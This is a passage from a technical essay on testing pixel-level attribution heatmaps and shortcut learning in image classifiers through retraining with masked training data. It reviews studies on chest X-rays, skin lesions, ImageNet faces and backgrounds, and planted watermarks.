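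Success over a single training step is weak evidence about longer training. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023), Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues slightly reduced the weight of one training example at a time and continued training from a saved network. At each step, they compared the change in test loss with the change influence scores had predicted. For a BERT language model, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, it started lower and declined steadily.

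This happened even though the runs used the same order of batches. Schioppa and colleagues attribute it to small differences between runs, which can grow exponentially as training continues. They conclude that researchers should judge influence scores by a limited number of fine-tuning steps, not by retraining. By that standard, the one-step experiment is a reasonable test of a gradient-based score.

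### Choosing the output to record

The loss suits a one-step test because the heatmaps come from gradients of the loss. It is less suitable for averaging over test images. With two classes and a correct-class margin of m, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Lowering the margin from 8 to 5 raises the loss by 0.006, while lowering it from 0 to −3 raises the loss by 2.36. An average change in loss therefore mostly reflects images that the network misclassifies or classifies correctly by only a small margin.

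Loss can't fall below zero, so the loss on a test image whose correct class already has a probability above 0.80 can't fall by 0.2175, the table's average for whole pictures. The loss on other test images must have fallen by more to produce that average.

The predicted class often gives no information. Ilyas and colleagues found that for more than 30% of CIFAR-10 test images, either all their networks were right or all were wrong. To compare possible outputs, they trained 200 networks on the same random subset and checked whether the values for each test image followed a normal distribution. Correctness, probability and loss did not for almost every image, but the margin was consistent with one. The margin therefore suits the earlier calculation of how many runs an experiment needs.

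*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) also prefers the margin to probability. But the margin depends on the strongest competing class, which can change from run to run. To explain a particular mistake, such as a sheep classified as a cow, it is better to record the difference between the sheep and cow logits in every run.

A retraining experiment should use the margin as its main output and also report how many runs change class, because a few very low values can pull the average margin below zero even when most runs are correct. The loss is still worth recording for comparison with the one-step results.

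### A stronger experiment

A stronger test would mask pictures that the network learned from. The experimenter could train on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and choose 50 test images that the network classifies correctly. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) starts its CIFAR-10 removal test this way, but with 100 test images. Because some attribution methods favour training pictures of the test image's class, the paper considers only those pictures. A method then gets no credit merely for finding the right class.

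For each test image, the experimenter would select the 200 most helpful training pictures of its class. This number is reasonable because Ilyas and colleagues could change about half of all CIFAR-10 answers by removing fewer than 200 well-chosen pictures. In each picture, the experimenter would find the 16 × 16 square with the highest total heatmap score, which covers a quarter of the area. There would then be three sets of runs for each test image:

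- Mask the highlighted square in all 200 pictures.
- Mask another square of the same size in the same pictures, with a similar amount of detail.
- Drop the 200 pictures entirely.

All 50 test images can share one set of runs with nothing masked. With 20 seeds per set, the number Ilyas and colleagues used for each altered training set, the experiment needs 3,020 runs. Their fast ResNet-9 took 17 seconds to train on half of CIFAR-10 on one A100 graphics processor. If the full set takes twice as long, the experiment needs about 29 hours on one A100. Their training procedure also masks a random 8 × 8 square in each picture. The experimenter should turn this off because it makes the network more likely to rely on many parts of an object.

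The runs without the 200 pictures show whether those pictures matter at all. If the margin hardly changes, the experiment can't test the heatmaps, because either the ranking selected the wrong pictures or the network learned the same thing from others.

If dropping the pictures lowers the margin, comparing the effects of masking the two squares tests the heatmaps. The heatmaps pass if masking the highlighted squares lowers the margin clearly more than masking the control squares, on average over the 50 test images. If the two masks have about the same effect, and the interval is narrow enough to rule out a useful difference, the heatmaps add nothing to the ranking of whole pictures for regions of this size. If masking the control squares lowers the margin more, that would mean the heatmaps highlight the wrong regions.

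The same runs can also test whether the heatmaps are specific to a test image. If they are, masking the squares chosen for one picture of a dog should change the model's answer for that picture more than its answers for the other test dogs. If all the answers change equally, the heatmaps may mark what is typical of dogs rather than what matters for that answer.

The experimenter should repeat a positive result with new seeds. Ilyas and colleagues used noisy retraining results to estimate how many training images they had to remove to make a model misclassify each test image. When they removed that many and retrained, the new models misclassified only 67% of the test images.

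## Removing one kind of region from a whole training set

The CIFAR-10 experiment proposed above would mask 200 training pictures for each test image. Several groups have instead masked the same kind of content, such as lungs or faces, in every picture of a dataset and then trained new networks. These networks have no unmasked examples of that content to learn from, so redundancy within that kind of region can't hide an effect. But most of these groups also masked the test images, as ROAR does, and reported performance over a whole test set, so their results don't show how masking the training data affects a single prediction.

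### Chest X-rays with the lungs blacked out

In early 2020, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Most of them took all their COVID-19 X-rays from one small public repository and their other X-rays from different collections. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, suspected that a network could score well by recognising which collection an X-ray came from.

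They combined the repository, which then held 144 frontal X-rays, with three larger collections, one of them made up of children's X-rays. They scaled each picture to 360 pixels on its shorter side and blacked out a central square of up to 300 × 300 pixels, which hid most of the lungs. They then fine-tuned AlexNet to identify the source of each picture rather than diagnose the patient.

The measure of success was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network scores a random picture from one group higher than a random picture from the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With the largest square, the AUCs for telling the COVID-19 repository from the other three collections were 0.928, 0.987 and 0.993. Evening out the contrast and trimming the edges hardly lowered the AUC, which was still at least 0.92.

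Maguolo and Nanni review a study that reported 98% accuracy on 50 COVID-19 X-rays from the repository and 50 healthy ones from the children's collection. A network can tell these two collections apart almost perfectly with most of the lungs hidden, so the 98% is very weak evidence that the study's network had learned to detect the disease. The network may still have learned this, since its training images were unmasked and showed the lungs.

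In a second experiment, Maguolo and Nanni trained networks to separate the repository from two of the collections and tested them on the third. The AUC was now between 0.36 and 0.68, and the networks labelled nearly every picture as COVID-19. Maguolo and Nanni suggest that the repository has no distinctive look because doctors all over the world contributed to it. The networks had probably learned to recognise the other two collections and label everything else as COVID-19.

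### Skin photographs without the lesion

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, removed the lesion from images in stages. They trained networks to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, using 2,594 close-up photographs from the ISIC Archive, a public collection. They first blacked out the lesion along its outline, which left its shape visible. Next they covered it with a black rectangle, which hid the shape but still revealed the size. In the last version, the rectangle covered at least 250 × 250 pixels of a 299 × 299 picture, or about 70% of the area. They fine-tuned a separate network on each version and masked the test pictures in the same way.

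A year later, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) repeated the experiment with one more change in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*. They replaced everything around the lesion with the average of the training pictures, which removed hair, rulers and ink marks from the surrounding skin.

| Surroundings of the lesion | Lesion visible | Blacked out along its outline | Behind a rectangle | Behind a rectangle of about 70% |
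|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.3 | 77.3 | 77.1 | 71.1 |
| Replaced by the average picture | 81.5 | 72.7 | 67.0 | 59.8 |

*AUC in per cent on ISIC photographs, from the 2020 paper by Bissoto and colleagues. Guessing gives 50.*

The networks in the first row reached 71.1% without seeing any of the lesion. In an earlier study, 157 German dermatologists had reached 67% on whole photographs from the same archive. This comparison favors the networks, because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 pictures and had not trained on the archive's peculiarities. As a check, the 2019 study trained a network on completely black pictures, and its AUC was 50%, the level expected by chance.

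The second row suggests that part of the 71.1% came from the mask. When every picture has the same surroundings and a rectangle covers the lesion, only the rectangle should differ between pictures. Yet the AUC was 67.0% with tight rectangles and 59.8% with large ones. A tight rectangle shows the lesion's size, which is a genuine sign of melanoma. Large rectangles also varied, because they grew when a lesion needed more room and the edge of the picture cut them off when the lesion lay to one side. AUC values don't strictly add up, but the large rectangle alone gave almost 10 of the 21 points by which 71.1% exceeds guessing. Bissoto and colleagues also found that networks trained with rectangles tended to group pictures by the size and position of the lesion.

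The rest of the 21 points presumably came from the skin around the lesion, but the researchers couldn't identify what in it the networks were using. They labelled seven possible sources by hand, including dark corners, rulers, ink marks and coloured patches, and found that each correlated only modestly with the diagnosis. The networks may have combined several weak cues, or picked up differences between cameras that people can't see. Masking the lesion in every image can show that the rest of the picture is informative, but finding the informative part would take further training runs that mask the rulers, ink marks and other features one at a time.

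Unlike the X-ray shortcut, this one worked on an unfamiliar collection. Networks trained on ISIC pictures with the largest rectangle reached 71.5% on the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. The 2019 paper suggests that the two collections may share the same bias, in which case testing on new data will not always reveal a shortcut.

### Why an available shortcut may go unused

Suppose that a ruler appears mostly beside malignant lesions. A network trained on whole photographs might judge by the lesion, the ruler or both, with about equal accuracy. If an experimenter blacks out the lesions and retrains, the new network will judge by the ruler whatever the original did, so the result can't reveal which the original used. High accuracy without the lesions proves that a shortcut is available and that this training procedure can learn it when it has nothing better. In the terms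 used earlier, this is a finding about the training algorithm, not the finished model.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, made five versions of 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish hospital collection: whole pictures, pictures without the lungs, pictures with only the lungs, and the last two again with a box around the lungs in place of their outline. They fine-tuned five networks on each version to recognise five conditions, then tested every network on all five versions. Testing networks on masks they had not trained on came closer to showing what the finished model relies on.

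The networks trained without the lungs did well on similar pictures. Even with the whole box blacked out, the AUC was at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia, the lowest result for any condition. A simple classifier given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia. The pixels outside the lungs therefore carry more information about the diagnosis than those three facts.

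The networks trained on whole pictures are the ones whose results bear on an actual model. For all five conditions, they did better on pictures without the lungs than on pictures with only the lungs. When only the lungs were visible, cut out along their outline, the networks' AUC was close to or below 0.5 for three of the conditions.

A network's success on images without lungs is stronger evidence than its failure on images of lungs alone. It may fail on lungs against a black background because it has never seen such a picture, so the failure doesn't prove that it ignores the lungs. But if it ranks patients well without seeing their lungs, unfamiliarity can't explain the result. It must have learned something from the area around the lungs, even though the lungs were fully visible during training.

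The information outside the lungs may be medically relevant rather than a shortcut. The heart lies there, and doctors diagnose an enlarged heart, one of the five conditions, by its size. Sourget and colleagues therefore asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read a sample of the pictures. The pictures without lungs included 35 cases of the conditions, and the resident found two, one of them an enlarged heart. This supports the suspicion of a shortcut, although a network may also pick up genuine signs that a doctor misses. Sourget and colleagues claim only that their method measures the risk of shortcut learning.

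Poor accuracy without the diseased area doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because masking the whole area also removes any shortcut inside it. They repeated the experiment on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, in which doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. The AUC was 0.58 with the disc masked, or 0.44 when the mask was a box, and 0.78 with only the disc visible. But when they slightly enlarged the visible area in only the glaucoma pictures, the network trained on discs separated the two classes perfectly. They conclude that the network judges by the size of the disc, which on its own is not a sign of glaucoma. However, the enlargement also exposed a thin ring of tissue around the disc, and the network may have reacted to that.

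### ImageNet without faces

Only three of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), but many pictures in other classes also show people. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) wanted to protect these people's privacy and find out how much doing so would reduce accuracy. Using a commercial face detector and paid human checkers, they found 562,626 faces in 243,198 pictures, 17% of the collection.

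They made one version with blurred faces and another with each face covered in ImageNet's mean colour. They trained a range of networks from scratch on each version, with three seeds per network, and tested them on pictures altered the same way. They counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's five highest-scoring ones. Blurring the faces lowered this accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on average, and covering them lowered it by 0.7.

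Overall, networks can learn to classify ImageNet without faces. But the effect on pictures with faces may be larger than the average suggests. If the whole 0.7-point drop in accuracy came from the 17% of pictures with faces, accuracy on those pictures fell by about 4 points. The figures also don't show whether a network trained on the original pictures uses faces. It might well use them for the class "bridegroom", where 97.5% of the pictures contain a face, while a network trained without faces could use the suit and the flowers instead.

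Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on four other tasks. Networks that had never seen an uncovered face in ImageNet did about as well as the others, even at recognising attributes of faces. The fine-tuning pictures for that task showed faces, so the networks could learn from them what they had missed in pretraining. The same kind of recovery is likely when a region is masked in the pretraining data but still appears in the fine-tuning data.

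### Training on backgrounds alone

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) removed the object instead and kept the background. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, with 5,045 training pictures each. In one version they blacked out a box around the object, in another they filled the box with tiles of background, and in a third they blacked out the object along its outline.

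Networks trained on any of these versions classified about 40 to 50% of test pictures correctly, whether those pictures were masked in the same way or intact. Guessing would get 11%. (*Shape-guided Object Inpainting* attributes a figure of over 70% to this work.) Testing on intact pictures is an insertion test on the scale of a whole dataset, because the training pictures contain only background and the test pictures are complete.

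Xiao and colleagues tested separately whether ordinary networks use the background. They cut objects out of test pictures and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures, either of the same class or of a random class. Both kinds of picture have the same traces of cutting and pasting, so a difference in accuracy must come from whether the background matches the object. Two of their networks were ResNet-50s, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on its pictures of the nine classes.

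| Test pictures | Trained on the nine classes | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3 | 96.2 |
| Background only | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| Object on a background of its own class | 89.9 | 82.3 |
| Object on a background of a random class | 75.6 | 76.3 |

*Accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks in per cent, from Xiao and colleagues.*

The two networks are equally accurate on ordinary pictures, and the backgrounds of the nine classes were available to both during training. But a mismatched background lowered the first network's accuracy by 14.3 points and the second's by only 6.0. Training new networks on backgrounds alone would have shown that the shortcut exists, but not that one network relied on it more than twice as much as the other. Xiao and colleagues examined whether the number of classes or the amount of data caused the difference, but found no evidence for either.

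They also trained networks on pictures with random backgrounds, which removes the connection between background and label but keeps backgrounds in the training set. These networks reached only 15% accuracy on backgrounds alone. They were 17.3 points more accurate than networks trained on the original pictures when tested on objects with random backgrounds, but less accurate on the original pictures. Unlike black masks, random backgrounds leave no holes in the training pictures, so the network can't learn to expect them.

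### Transformations in place of masks

Some differences between datasets don't lie in any particular region. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) follows up an earlier finding that networks can identify which of several large collections a picture comes from, much as AlexNet did with the X-rays. After training on a million pictures from each of three web collections, a modern convolutional network called ConvNeXt-Tiny identified the right collection for 82.0% of new pictures, compared with 33% for guessing.

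To find out which information identifies a picture's source, the study reduces every picture to one type of information and trains a new network on the result. A depth map, for instance, records the distance to each point in the scene but discards colour and texture. If a network can still identify the source from depth maps, the collections differ in the spatial layout of their scenes. As with backgrounds, good accuracy shows that this information is enough to identify the source, but a network trained on the full pictures may use texture instead.

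The same approach could test suspected causes that have no outline, such as a camera's colour balance. The experimenter would convert all the training pictures to greyscale, retrain the network, and check its answer on the test picture. If the aim is to explain an answer to a colour picture, the test picture would have to stay in colour, and the experiment would then need a control for the mismatch with the greyscale training pictures.

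### One watermark in three training sets

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) added the shortcut themselves, so they knew what it was. They made three datasets from 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. The confounded dataset had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, the balanced one had it on half of each class, and the third had no watermarks. For each dataset, they trained 25 networks, using five random splits of the data and five sets of starting weights.

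| Training pictures | Tested on confounded pictures | Tested on balanced pictures | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

*AUC in per cent for telling dogs from cats, from Clark and colleagues.*

The first row shows that the confounded networks had learned the shortcut. Their AUC fell by 13 points when the watermark stopped predicting the class, while the balanced networks did equally well on both kinds of test picture. All the networks trained on the same animals, so the drop must come from the watermark's connection with the label in training.

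Clark and colleagues then applied five common heatmap methods to test pictures with and without the watermark. Pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance in all three groups of networks, although the watermark should have stood out mainly for the confounded networks if heatmaps showed what a network has learned. Whether a network had trained on confounded or balanced data explained only 2 to 3% of the variation in this score, whereas the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained at least 45%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge filter that doesn't use the network at all. Some maps also depended on how the pictures were encoded. When high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones, two of the methods gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without the watermark.

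The heatmaps may be partly right about the other two groups. A balanced network might detect the watermark to subtract it from the animal underneath, as the linear model in the ROAR study used uninformative features to cancel noise. The networks trained without watermarks did somewhat worse when watermarks appeared, so the watermarks must have affected their outputs. But someone who saw a bright watermark on any of these maps would probably conclude that the network had learned a shortcut, which would be wrong for two of the three groups.

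These were heatmaps of test pictures, and Clark and colleagues did not examine the training maps of Bacha and George. But both kinds of map depend on derivatives with respect to pixels, so the training map in the red-square experiment could have marked the square partly because it was conspicuous. An experimenter could check this by adapting the design of the three datasets. One group of networks would train with the square on sheep only, and another with the square on half of each class. The experimenter would then compute both groups' maps for the same training pictures of sheep with squares. If the square stands out equally in both groups, the maps don't show that the networks learned a connection between the square and the label.

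### Coloured patches covered with skin

In their 2026 skin-patch experiment, Yang and colleagues (a different group from the one that covered the faces) studied a shortcut that nobody had planted, the coloured patches beside some benign lesions. Skin copied from the same photograph is a better fill for these patches than a black rectangle, because the rectangle's conspicuous shape could become a new sign of a benign lesion.

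The network kept much of its preference for patches after fine-tuning on 10 or 20 cleaned photographs. That result warrants caution because Yang and colleagues retrained only the last convolutional layer, so whatever the earlier layers had learned about patches stayed in place. They also used a step size only a hundredth of the one they used for ordinary photographs.

Fine-tuning on 20 cleaned photographs raised overall accuracy from 79.0 to 80.5% but lowered accuracy on photographs without a patch, so overall accuracy alone would have been misleading. The paper's own method, which directly edits the weights of selected layers, needed ten cleaned photographs to shrink the advantage of having a patch from 26 points to 1.5. This method was designed to repair a network, and its success doesn't show which training pictures led the network to use patches.

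To answer that question, the experimenter would have to cover the patches in every training photograph and repeat the fine-tuning from the pretrained weights. A control run would instead copy skin over patch-free areas of the same size in the same photographs. If the networks retrained with covered patches no longer favour lesions with a patch and the control networks still do, the preference came from the patches in the training data.

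### Comparison with the test of a single prediction

Masking one kind of region throughout a training set prevents the network from learning from other copies of it, but only if the experimenter found every copy. The network can still learn to use different content, as when adversarial erasing made networks rely on a dog's body instead of its head. Masking more images increases the training pressure to use such a replacement.

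Masking every patch also makes it impossible to trace an effect to particular training pictures. If it changes the model's answer for one lesion, the patches as a group were responsible, but the experiment doesn't show whether 20 of the photographs would have been enough. This hardly matters to a team that wants to clean its dataset, but it does matter to someone checking a method like Bacha and George's, which identifies specific pictures and specific pixels within them.

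Averages also make it harder to explain a single answer, because an average can drop by only 0.7 points even when many answers changed in opposite directions. The COVID-19 and face experiments also masked the test pictures, so they can't show how the retrained networks would have answered on the unmasked originals.

A new experiment could easily avoid both problems by keeping the test pictures intact and recording the output for each one in every run. The same networks can then be used to study any number of test pictures, because the mask doesn't depend on which answer is being studied. With 20 seeds each for the masked, control and unmasked data, 60 runs would be enough to study every picture in the test set. The CIFAR-10 design in the previous section needs 3,020 runs for 50 test pictures, because each test picture has its own list of training pictures to mask.
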